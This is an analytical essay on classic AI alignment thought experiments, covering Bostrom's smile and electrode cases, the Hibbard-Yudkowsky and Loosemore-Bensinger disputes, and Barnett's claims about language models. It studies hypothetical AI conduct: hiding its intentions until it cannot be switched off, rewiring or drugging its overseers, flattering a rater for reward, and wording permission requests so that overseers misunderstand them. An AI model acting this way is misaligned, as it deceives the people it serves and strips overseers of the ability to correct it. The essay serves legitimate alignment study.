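# Would an AI that understands what people want still change the people it answers to?

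## What are the examples of forced smiles and dopamine drips meant to show?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. The people a system is meant to act for are its principals, who could be a single user, a firm or perhaps everybody. An old worry in the field is that a very capable system given a kind-sounding goal, such as making people happy or winning their approval, might achieve it by changing the people themselves. It might drug them, rewire their brains or manipulate them until they count as happy. The best-known versions are a handful of short thought experiments from the early 2010s, before chatbots could discuss human wishes fluently.

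### Smiles, drips and jars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the longest version, a series of proposals that each fail. Programmers give a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, the goal "Make us smile", and it paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. The programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, so the machine stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls them. The programmers then ask for the inner state instead of outward signs, with the goal "Make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

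Bostrom then notes that electrodes would be an inefficient way to produce pleasure. A better plan would be to copy people's minds onto computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it endlessly on fast hardware, provided that the copies count as "us". Giving the machine a conscience wouldn't help either, because a machine whose goal is to avoid pangs of guilt would remove whatever part of itself produces guilt.

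His name for all these cases is perverse instantiation: satisfying the stated goal in a way its authors did not intend.

The dopamine drip comes from *Moral Machines*, a 2012 New Yorker article in which the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore (2014) quotes the line in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* in order to attack it. Luke Muehlhauser gives a similar example in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a superintelligence programmed to maximise happiness finds that it can rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars, which is less work than running a utopia for people with the complicated tastes they have now.

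Bostrom and Muehlhauser give slightly different reasons why the bad plan wins. Bostrom's machine chooses facial paralysis because it achieves the goal to a greater degree. Good jokes might make someone smile for an hour a day, while paralysis would hold the smile for all twenty-four. Muehlhauser's machine chooses the jars because they are easier. For a machine with limited resources, the two reasons are nearly equivalent, since using fewer resources on each smile leaves more for further smiles.

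### Why the repairs keep failing

Ordinarily, something good happens, the person feels pleasure, the motor cortex sends a signal, and the muscles contract into a smile. If a machine's goal specifies only one of these steps, the machine can produce that step directly and skip everything before it. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, describes the machine as intervening on muscles or neurochemicals and bypassing the parts of the world that usually make people happy. Each of Bostrom's repairs to the goal moves the intervention one step earlier, but none restores the good event that was supposed to come first.

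Let U be the score that the programmers wrote down and V the ranking they would give if they could see every plan laid out. The machine picks the available plan with the highest U. While the machine is weak, the available plans include jokes, presents and helpful answers, and the best plan by U is also quite good by V. Giving the machine more plans can't lower the highest available U, but the plan that achieves it may be bad by V. A repair such as "but leave the facial muscles alone" rules out some plans, and the machine then picks the one with the highest U among the rest, which may be just as bad.

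MIRI describes the same problem with prohibitions. A machine forbidden to cause harm can rewire people to feel no pain if harm is defined as pain, or rewire their desires if harm is defined as thwarting desires. Listing every forbidden action is no better, and Muehlhauser compares it to a cake recipe that lists only what to leave out.

"Make us happy" is harder to interpret than "Make us smile". Bostrom supposes that the programmers have given the machine the goal of making people happy, and sets aside how they did it. But many people would deny that a one-minute loop of drugged ecstasy is happiness. On their view, the programmers failed and gave the machine the concept of pleasure instead. Others would say that the loop is happiness, but that people want other things too. The example works on either reading. It shows a badly captured concept on the first and an incomplete list of values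 on the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, argued for the second reading. In a passage quoted in a review of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he imagines a species with nearly all of human value but a much weaker sense of boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with trivial variations, and so lose almost everything else people value.

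### A thought experiment about a design

These examples assume a particular kind of machine. In Bostrom's framework, a programmer picks a human value, such as happiness, and tries to express it as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The machine then takes whichever action it expects to yield the highest number. It also has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which means nobody can stop it. If the machine had no fixed utility function, did not maximise one, or could be stopped, the same conclusion would need a new argument.

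Bostrom considers one such change, in which the machine stops at the first plan it judges to be, say, 95% likely to succeed. He replies that nothing guarantees a person would find this plan sensible, and that it might even be the extreme plan, if that one comes up first. This shows that a "good enough" rule doesn't guarantee a sensible plan, but not that such a machine would probably do something monstrous.

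Nobody has watched a machine do any of these things, and none of the three authors attaches a probability to smiles, drips or jars. Bostrom says that his plans are only illustrations and that a superintelligence might find others. In his related paper-clip case, a machine told to make paper clips sacrifices everything else to that end. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, describes that case as a device for exposing flaws in how people picture superintelligence. The smile cases similarly challenge a different intuition. Making paper clips without limit is an obviously silly goal, but Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), an interview with Bostrom, introduced smiles and happiness as goals that seem perfectly safe.

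Bostrom also draws a general warning from the examples. He concludes that even when people can see no perverse reading of a proposed goal, they should keep worrying that it has one, because a superintelligence may find what they could not. A few failed goals cannot establish this about every goal, and the advice is hard to test, because failing to find a perverse reading would never count against it. The examples do support the more modest claim that a goal can sound harmless, survive several rounds of patching, and still rank a horrible plan first. The IEET reviewer was similarly unsure, writing in effect that outlandish possibilities may or may not become probable once a machine is advanced enough.

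### The machine may know perfectly well

Many readers of the smile story object that an AI that clever would surely realise nobody meant this. Bostrom raises the objection himself and grants that it might: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But he says its final goal is to make people happy, and nobody gave it the goal of doing what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code.

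So the examples do not depend on the machine being stupid. Bostrom argues that understanding makes matters worse, because a machine that knows what its programmers meant can pretend to share their aims until it is too strong for them to switch off or alter.

Bostrom also tells a story about an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can do this only by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money, and it gets better at all of these as it grows more capable. Eventually it sees that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and more reliably. Bostrom grants that the sponsor might not have wanted to become "a grinning idiot", but the plan scores highest, so the AI carries it out, or hides the idea until nobody can resist. The AI's goal was the same throughout. Until it thought of the electrodes, it would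 have behaved just like an AI that wanted what the sponsor wanted, so the sponsor's satisfaction was poor evidence about which kind of AI he had.

### An assistant and the user who rates it

Engineers do not build today's chatbots by writing "Make us happy" into a program. We can see what still applies from the examples by considering an assistant that answers one user's questions and drafts her letters.

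She wants help, such as correct answers and letters worth sending. No training procedure can take "help" as an input, so the engineers use something they can record. The assistant occasionally offers her two drafts, and she picks the better one. Her picks are a proxy, a measurable or learned quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. She is also the evaluator here, the person who scores the system's behaviour. The principal and the evaluator can be different people, and firms often pay strangers to do much of the rating.

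A rater's choices between replies are slow to collect, so the engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a request and a reply and returns a single number, r. The engineers adjust it until its numbers fit the recorded choices, commonly with a formula that sets the probability of the rater preferring reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for A means the rater should pick it about 88% of the time.

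Engineers then train the assistant itself. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the assistant's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely. Training on human feedback repeats these steps many thousands of times. The reward model is one kind of approval model, a learned predictor of how favourably people would judge an action, plan or outcome. Engineers can also use an approval model without further training, by having the assistant propose many plans and carry out the one with the best score.

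The proxy can fail even in this ordinary case. If the user tends to pick the draft that flatters her, flattery raises the score whether or not the letter is any good. Bostrom's example of the sponsor has the same problem, but with a far more powerful AI. An assistant able to keep its user sedated and cheerful could get excellent ratings.

The assistant's goal is less clear. The programmers in Bostrom's example wrote down their AI's goal, but the assistant's engineers wrote down a training procedure, so its "goal" can only mean whatever its choices reliably steer towards after training. That might be the user's benefit, what she picks, the reward model's score, or something else that happened to go along with high scores during training.

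### Three questions that the stories run together

Here, a system knows that a plan is unwanted if it correctly predicts that the user would object. This is easy to test in the assistant by describing the sedation plan to it and asking whether she would. Bostrom says a superintelligence may well know that its plan is unwanted.

A capable system's prediction that "she would hate this" counts against a plan only if the system gives it weight when ranking plans. In Bostrom's design, the system treats the prediction as information about obstacles, because people who object may try to switch the system off. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, an essay on this disagreement, argues that understanding a request does not make a system want to fulfil it, since goals guide actions and are different from knowledge. Similarly, a salesman can know exactly why a customer doesn't need the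 extended warranty and still try to sell it.

Even if a learned concept of approval steers the system, the concept may not stay accurate under strong search. Suppose the engineers have dealt with the previous problem, and the assistant does rank its plans by a learned model of what the user would approve. The sedation plan now loses, provided that the model scores it correctly. But the model learned from ordinary letters and answers. MIRI raised two doubts about an early relative of this scheme, in which human judges would rate thousands of cases and a machine would extract the moral principles behind the ratings. Cases from the present world may not prepare the machine for a world that a superintelligence has reshaped. The machine may also learn a coincidental pattern, as in a parable that Muehlhauser retells. Researchers train a program on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of trees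 without tanks. It sorts the remaining 100 photographs perfectly but does badly on new ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the program had learned to recognise clouds.

A planner that scores a million plans and keeps the top one is in a worse position than the tank program, which was at least not shown photographs chosen to fool it. If the approval model badly overrates even a few of those plans, one of them has a good chance of ranking first. "Strong search" means this sort of selection over many plans, including strange ones. It can turn a rare mistake in the model into the plan the system carries out.

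The three questions can have any combination of answers, so it matters which one a piece of evidence addresses. If a chatbot explains fluently why nobody wants to live in a jar, that settles whether that chatbot understands the problem with that plan, but leaves the other two questions open. Bostrom's machine knows what people want but isn't steered by that knowledge. Yudkowsky's example of tiny molecular smiley faces, which a network trained to recognise smiles might accept as real ones, concerns the accuracy of learned concepts. Loosemore calls the whole family of scenarios incoherent, and objects mainly to the idea that a machine could know what people want without being steered by it. He denies that a machine which knew that its own reasoning could go wrong would carry on regardless while its programmers protested.

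## Is a superintelligence that drugs people to please them a contradiction?

The argument that these stories are incoherent began more than a decade before Loosemore's paper, in a dispute over a proposal to build machines that love people.

### Machines that love people

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for a computer graphics magazine. He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions rather than govern them by laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because laws are ambiguous and he didn't like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more capable machines as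 their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it. The capable machines could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximised average human happiness might bring about the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. He suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He didn't say how to turn this into a scoring rule.

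Yudkowsky was already attacking the plan in 2003, and Hibbard (2003) quotes his objection in a mailing-list message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky wrote that "euphoride" (by its name, a drug that causes euphoria) would satisfy the recogniser, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the plan would seem to work while the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight over doing so.

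The drug and the mannequins are different failures. A recogniser that accepts a mannequin is wrong because nobody there is happy, but one that accepts a drugged person may be right, since a real human being is smiling and perhaps feels wonderful. A better recogniser therefore fixes the first failure but not the second. Even so, most of the later argument was about false smiles. Loosemore, for example, quotes passages from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk in which a superintelligence that takes its values from a smile-recognising network tiles the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

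### Telling a smiley from a face

After reading a draft of that chapter, Hibbard (2006) pointed out in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple networks can learn the difference, and that face-recognition systems were already identifying particular people in surveillance video.

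Yudkowsky (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a tiny smiley, since pictures of the two are different strings of ones and zeros. He doubted whether it would sort them into good and bad examples as people would. In his example, a machine is trained on a list of three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". It is then given eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three tiny smileys, some galaxies and some nanofactories. The programmers hope that it will mark only the two human smiles "plus", but a machine could fit the training list perfectly and still mark the smileys "plus" as well.

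Eighteen items can be sorted into two piles in 2^18, or 262,144, ways, and the training list alone logically rules out none of them. How the machine learns, not how much computing power it has, determines which sorting it picks. Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the story of the tank photographs. Someone who wanted to detect cloudy days could have used the same pictures and labels with a slightly different learning method, and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

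How well this answers Hibbard depends on which of his designs we consider. In the 2001 version, engineers freeze the recogniser before they build the capable machine. The machine's general knowledge keeps improving, but the frozen recogniser still determines its reward. The machine can therefore know that smileys are not happy people and still be rewarded for making them, because the recogniser scores them as happy people. So, at least in that design, there is no contradiction in a superintelligence filling the galaxy with smileys.

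But Hibbard told Yudkowsky in June 2006 that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition in a 2004 paper, and asked him to criticise the newer version. As Yudkowsky describes it, the machine learns its definition of happiness from observed human agreement, and happiness under that definition then trains its behaviour. In this design, a more intelligent machine should have a better recogniser. In his emailed answer of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree closely enough on classifications to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn the same classifications if its learning rewards it for agreeing with humans. On this argument, the machine will agree that a molecular smiley is not a human, because nearly everyone does.

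That seems right, but much depends on the "if", because some part of the machine has to register that a human has agreed. Yudkowsky's example of the problem with this design was a supply of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could answer that, by general consensus, a speaker isn't a human either. But that consensus doesn't rule out a drugged human who says yes, because everybody classifies her as human.

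Hibbard did not claim certainty, because he thought a proof of permanent friendliness was impossible and "more likely" was about as good as anyone could get. He also complained, fairly, that Yudkowsky believed reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment) couldn't produce real intelligence. If Yudkowsky was right, a machine built that way would never be dangerous, and its friendliness wouldn't matter.

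### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore sided with Hibbard and tried to turn the complaint about smileys into a general argument, starting with the happy people in jars. He argues that we would think a person mad for seriously proposing to rewire everyone's brain against their will to make them happy, and he asks why the same proposal should count as superintelligent when a machine makes it.

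He thinks the people who tell these stories have one kind of machine in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols, each standing for an identifiable thing in the world. Logical rules join the symbols into statements, each with a degree of truth. A separate goal system holds a list of goals written in the same language, breaks them into subgoals, and tries to maximize expected utility.

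Loosemore says that storytellers add the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" to this design without saying so. Under this doctrine, when the machine finds evidence that its conclusion is unsound, it cannot consider that its reasoning went wrong. It can hold uncertain beliefs and even assign each a probability, but it never checks whether the process that produced them was sound.

A superintelligence would know better, because it would know its own weaknesses, of which Loosemore lists five. Its more abstract symbols have no clear reference in the world. New information can overturn old knowledge. Its probabilities may contain errors. Engineers may still be revising its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects. Limited resources force it to cut searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where the search happened to stop. The machine is clever enough to know all this about itself, and its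 programmers tell it that the drip plan is plainly the product of a design error, yet the story can continue only if it replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls this clash the heart of his argument in the longer version of the paper, published by the IEET.

He adds that a system that ignored glaring evidence of error in this case would probably have done so many times before, and it is hard to see how such a system could have become superintelligent.

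Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which a great many small units are linked by weak constraints. Each constraint favours some combinations of states over others, but other constraints can override it. The units keep adjusting until they have satisfied as many constraints as they can. The system's motivation works the same way as its thought. Any plan is subject to thousands of weak constraints to do with consent, health, company, work and so on, instead of one line of code about pleasure. The drip would satisfy a few of these constraints and violate most of them.

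He notes that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas there were already about seven billion swarm-relaxation intelligences, namely people. This is decent evidence that the design can produce intelligence, but weaker evidence that it's safe, since some people are con men and drug dealers. The design also doesn't specify where the constraints come from. A network that settles towards fewer violated constraints is still improving a score, even if nobody wrote it down. If its constraints about consent are missing or too weak, it can settle on drugging people.

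Loosemore ends the paper by predicting that somebody building a logical AI would enlist it to help with its own redesign, and that it would report the contradiction at its core long before it had access to any dopamine. It would recommend turning itself into a swarm-relaxation system, because it would predict instability otherwise. The code that checks plans against the designers' intentions would then determine which plans go ahead. Loosemore concludes that even the worst-designed system would not end up drugging people to please them.

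The last step does not follow from the earlier ones. A machine that repairs its reasoning still has to choose among possible repairs, and in Loosemore's own logical design it chooses by expected utility. By that standard, a repair that made its reasoning more reliable but kept the old goal would score higher than one that let the designers' intentions overrule that goal, unless the goal already favoured those intentions.

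### Doubting the plan and doubting the goal

The kind of machine Loosemore criticizes scores each plan a by adding up P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the probability that the plan leads to outcome o and U(o) is that outcome's value under the machine's goal. Evidence that the machine reasons badly should change P but has no direct effect on U.

In Bostrom's comparison, jokes produce one hour of smiling a day and facial paralysis produces twenty-four. If the paralysis plan might fail and produce no smiling, a machine humble enough to lower its confidence in the plan from certainty to 50% still expects twelve hours from it. The machine would expect more smiling from jokes only if its confidence fell below one in twenty-four, about 4%. So a machine can accept everything on Loosemore's list about its own fallibility, run every sanity check on its engineering, and still go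 ahead with the paralysis.

Suppose instead that the machine's goal is to do whatever its programmers meant. It is 95% sure that they meant hours of smiling, and 5% sure that they meant people's welfare, on which paralysis scores minus 1,000 and jokes score one. Paralysis now has an expected score of 0.95 × 24 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about minus 27, and jokes win easily. If the programmers protest, the 5% rises and the expected score of paralysis falls further. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two machines doesn't depend on the exact figures. Both machines learn the same thing from the protest about what people intended, but only the second has a goal that refers to those intentions.

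Loosemore treats these cases as the same when he has the programmers tell the machine that a design error conflicting with their intentions is "a perfect example" of a reasoning error. But a design error need not be a reasoning error. A machine told to maximise pleasure may reason correctly that the drip maximises pleasure, even though the programmers made a mistake when they wrote the goal.

The first item on his list is harder to dismiss. If the goal contains the word "happiness" and the machine is unsure what it refers to, then the machine is unsure about U as well as P, and the programmers are an excellent source of information about the word. But their information helps only if the symbol in the goal means what people mean by "happiness". In Hibbard's original design, it means whatever makes the frozen recogniser respond, and the machine could resolve any doubt about that by examining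 the recogniser.

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described a machine of this sort in 2012, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. Their "Golem Genie" has unprecedented power to reshape reality, and it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. They call the second property literalness and expect it to have unwanted consequences. Loosemore reads literalness as a plain statement of the infallibility doctrine, but it looks more like a statement about what the goal contains. A literal genie could doubt its own reasoning and still have no rule that mentions common sense.

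### The genie that knows

In a 2011 paper that Loosemore also quotes, Yudkowsky argues that people resist this because they imagine a ghost in the machine, an agent with decent instincts of its own that reads its code as instructions and corrects anything the programmer obviously got wrong. But the machine has no instincts apart from its code. If it reviews that code, it does so because other code makes it do so, and programmers can get that code wrong too.

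In 2013, Rob Bensinger made a related reply to an earlier article by Loosemore, using the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." The slogan restates Bostrom's point that a machine can understand an intention without having it as a goal.

Bensinger argues that it is hard to program a machine to do what people really mean, even if it will eventually be able to work that out, because the programmers have to write the goal first. They write it into an early, limited version of the machine, which he calls the seed, using their own imperfect understanding of human values. They could instruct the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them, but that instruction is also code, and the seed needs some criterion for "better values" before it can understand the phrase. The later machine could explain exactly how the programmers should have written that criterion, but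 only after they had written it.

Bensinger also doubted that meaning was an easier target than values. He thought that working out what a sentence means might involve thousands of separate problems, some of which might require knowing what the speaker wants. He added that if programmers found code that made a machine care about their true intentions, they would have solved the problem of safe AI, but they wouldn't have shown that the problem never existed.

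This is a sound reply to the claim that intelligence brings good intentions with it, but it doesn't show that good intentions are hard to install. The timing argument depends on the assumption that programmers must set the goal before the machine can understand it. If a machine understood ordinary language well before it became dangerous, programmers could use that understanding when setting the goal. Matthew Barnett later read Bensinger's essay with that possibility in mind.

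### Asking before acting

Yudkowsky called it an extremely good idea to include code that compares what the machine is about to do with what the programmers say they intended. But he warned that a preference to "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code" might be best fulfilled by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore imagines a machine that plans to fill the universe with smileys, asks the programmers, and gets a no, so it decides to abduct them and rewire them to say yes. His best question is why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire their brains without first asking them about that.

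Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different machines. Suppose a machine can choose between two plans. In the first, it does honest work that the programmers agree to beforehand, and their satisfaction afterwards is 7 out of 10. In the second, it rewires the programmers, which they would refuse if asked, and their satisfaction afterwards is 10. Yudkowsky's machine tries to make satisfaction as high as possible, so it chooses the second plan. Loosemore's machine has a constraint: it may carry out only plans that the programmers, as they are now, have approved. They reject the rewiring, so it chooses the first plan.

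Loosemore is right that a real constraint of this kind blocks the rewiring, and that Yudkowsky's example doesn't show otherwise. But his explanation of Yudkowsky's mistake is weaker. He says that Yudkowsky lets efficiency override the checking code, and that a trivial change in the order of the machine's directives would defeat the whole argument. The passage he quotes doesn't mention efficiency, but says that rewiring might fulfil the preference more fully. Moving "maximise the programmers' satisfaction" to the top of the list would make the machine more likely to rewire them. The machine needs a different kind of rule, one about what must happen before it acts.

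Such a rule is harder to write than it sounds. Somebody has to decide which actions need approval. A machine that asks before every tiny step is useless, but one that asks only about big plans can carry out a big plan in small steps without asking. The machine also chooses how to word its requests. One participant in the online debate answered Loosemore by describing a machine that never breaks the rule. It asks permission to build tiny machines that will increase human happiness, and the programmers agree because they see no reason to refuse. It then uses the tiny machines to take control of the programmers, a plan they would have hated had it been described to them. A machine might also persuade people to want the drip before it asks, without any rewiring.

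In each of these cases, the check is in force, but the machine's goal is still to get as many smiles as possible. It picks the request that leads to the highest score among those people would approve, so it has a reason to look for requests that people misunderstand. A constraint is safest when getting around it would do little to advance the machine's goal.

### Talking past each other

Loosemore clarified his position while defending his paper at length online. He objected to the idea of a machine that can outwit the whole human race when people try to unplug it, yet can't see that making people happy involves giving them some say in the matter. He denied having argued that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly would be too dumb to be dangerous.

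One opponent pointed out that the infallibility doctrine could mean either that a machine might do something stupid because it takes its conclusion to be correct, or that it might see that its plan is stupid by human standards but be built to carry it out anyway. Loosemore replied that he had meant something close to the second. He also agreed that MIRI's writers do not think a dangerous AI would believe itself infallible, and said he had only wanted a label for the behaviour they predict.

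He seems not to have noticed that this concession removes the logical contradiction in the paper. A machine that doesn't believe it is infallible has no belief that conflicts with its knowledge of its own errors. That leaves a machine whose behaviour people find appalling, which is what his opponents had been describing all along. They thought his talk of infallibility misunderstood their views, while he took their denials as a refusal to engage with his argument.

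Each side also accused the other of defining "intelligence" to suit its own argument. Loosemore objected in the paper that a formal definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter counts a single-minded optimiser as intelligent, contrary to ordinary usage. His critics said he had defined superintelligence as something too smart to use the drip, which ruled out any counterexample. Loosemore answered that the accusation fails if there are substantive grounds for thinking two different kinds of system are involved.

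He did have such grounds, though they were more about engineering than logic. In the same exchanges he granted that certain planning mechanisms absolutely would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories. He wasn't worried, because he thought those mechanisms produce incoherent behaviour everywhere, so a machine built on them would never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone. This repeats the argument about the machine's upbringing, but without claiming a contradiction.

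It is a better argument, but it has a gap. Mistakes about locks, chemistry or human suspicion make a machine worse at achieving its goals, so its training or its own experience will tend to correct them. Indifference to what the programmers meant doesn't hinder the machine in this way, except while the programmers can still punish it. A machine could therefore become very good at outwitting people and remain indifferent. Loosemore's argument requires the machine's competence and its concern for what the programmers meant to improve together, which might happen if its goals and its knowledge are parts of the same learning system.

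Some of Loosemore's defenders thought that connecting an AI's goals to what it learns was the natural way to build one. One of them wrote that walling the goals off would be like designing a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button, which is possible but takes extra work for no benefit. An opponent replied that connecting the goals to the knowledge isn't enough, because the words in the goal must also mean what people want them to mean. Neither side could point to a working example. Loosemore wrote in his paper that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, and he acknowledged in the longer version that nobody had built one by swarm relaxation either.

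## Do language models that grasp human values weaken the argument?

Loosemore and his opponents argued about machines that nobody had built. By 2023, people could talk to language models, networks that engineers train to predict human text and then usually train further to be helpful. Anyone could describe the dopamine drip to one and get a sensible explanation of why people would object. Whether this refutes the old worry depends on what the people who raised it had said would be difficult, which they and their critics dispute. Much of the dispute concerns one parable.

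### Wishing your mother out of a fire

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. You own an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until an outcome you have specified occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air.

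Suppose that an outcome o would ordinarily happen with probability p(o), and that the pump resets time with probability r(o) when it does. The chance that you end up with o is then proportional to p(o) × (1 − r(o)). In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. If a fireman would ordinarily carry your mother out one time in ten, and the gas main would explode one time in a million, the fireman remains the likelier result unless the explosion's chance of avoiding a reset is at least 100,000 times the fireman's.

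Adding conditions to the wish fails as badly as it did for Bostrom's programmers. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and it avoids outcomes where you press it above almost all others, but a burning beam crushes you before you can.

Yudkowsky then lists some of what the wish left out. You would rather she came out unburnt and not too traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog, but perhaps not the death of a stranger. He also asks about a convicted murderer who dies trying to save her. A finite message could describe every such judgement you would make, but it would be long. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the criteria you do, and you would hardly need to make wishes to a genie like that.

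In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to the parable because people were citing it as proof that he had once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He answers that the story is about how much information human values contain, and so how much has to get into whatever a superintelligence wants. He says it isn't about an AI, and he is right that a pump with no mind can't show what a mind would fail to understand. But the story does show somebody failing to specify a wish, which is the difficulty Matthew Barnett thought language models had eased.

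### What Barnett claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) grants that nobody at MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. His subject is value specification, which means producing a function that ranks outcomes as people would. He separates this from understanding, because a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or keep quiet. A function gives an answer for any outcome, so engineers can inspect its answers and, in principle, connect it to a planner.

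He then argues that MIRI had said value specification would be hard. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this pretty realistic as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He also drew separate arrows for choosing the objective and for getting the machine to pursue it, and treated both as work still to do.

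Barnett's evidence that this had become easier was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It could judge whether an outcome was good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person, and it gave its judgements in plain text that anyone could check. It also usually did what users meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett expected that engineers would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as a human's judgement. He thought it unfair to demand more, since Yudkowsky's parable was about the judgements that "you would make".

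He concluded that specifying values was easier than MIRI had portrayed, and that MIRI should therefore become somewhat more hopeful about alignment as a whole. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people. In the discussion that followed, he said that motivation seemed to be the hard part, and that solving it completely would probably require reading a network's inner workings, which researchers were not close to being able to do.

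Barnett's best point is about timing. Bensinger's 2013 essay relied on programmers having to write a goal before the machine could understand it. Barnett guessed that MIRI's writers had expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to make use of it. GPT-4 mastered it earlier than that, so programmers who want to refer to happiness, consent or manipulation no longer have to define those words in code. They can start from a network that already uses them much as people do.

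The historical question is harder to settle. Bensinger answered that MIRI had never thought such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett replied with a page from Arbital, an online reference work, which he took to be Yudkowsky's. According to the page, we would ideally want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and for a superintelligence this "probably solves the whole problem." On the other side, Soares pointed out that he had already warned, in the summary of his 2016 paper, that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. On this evidence, MIRI's writers treated both problems as real and always distinguished between them, though their most memorable stories were about badly written goals.

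### Predicting a preference and having one

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He sees a basic theoretical divide between getting something into a machine's predictions, which is easy, and getting it into the machine's preferences, which is hard. In his analogy, knowledge of human values helps with the hard task only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. The finished device might well include them, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will build it.

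He argues that complexity matters because a machine is less likely to acquire a complex goal by chance. If a goal takes 1,000 bits to state, the odds are one in 2^1000. One reader suggested that Barnett's answer amounts to a much shorter message, a piece of code that calls GPT and asks what's good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of the part he was playing.

Bensinger objected that you can also write "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" in very few bits, and nobody thinks that would solve much of alignment. Other participants thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger lacks the context of the decision, couldn't take it all in if you read it out, and is far too slow to consult about every step. A language model inside the planning system has none of these handicaps and is more like an adviser who shares your train of thought. Engineers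 already do something similar when they build the reward model that scores an assistant's replies, often starting from the language model itself. Stephen McAleese noted in the debate that the reward model should then contain all of the language model's knowledge.

That answers the complaint about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show that the system will follow it. An assistant with a built-in model of its user's opinions would have the full context and quickly identify the sedation plan as unwanted, but it might still carry out the plan.

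The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a more exact reason for doubting that better understanding helps. Once a machine has a good model of the world, it needs little extra information to specify human values, but other goals also become easier to specify. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal we want takes 50 extra bits and a rival that does equally well in training takes 40. If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, the rival is about 1,000 times likelier. A better world model that cuts 20 bits from each doesn't change that ratio. GPT-4 is evidence that the goal we want has become easy to specify, but Hubinger's argument depends on whether it has become easy relative to its rivals. He also thought the success of language models raised the chance that training produces a system that simply aims to predict, a goal that might be easier to specify than either of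 the other two.

Bensinger had a different explanation of why machines acquire knowledge more easily than the preferences people want them to have. He wrote that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because a defect in its reasoning tends to cause failures in many subjects at once, whereas a lack of concern for human welfare needn't make it worse at astrophysics. A commenter called 1a3orn answered that engineers decide which errors are penalised in training. If half the training examples reward the machine for treating people well, bad conduct lowers its reward as much as bad physics does.

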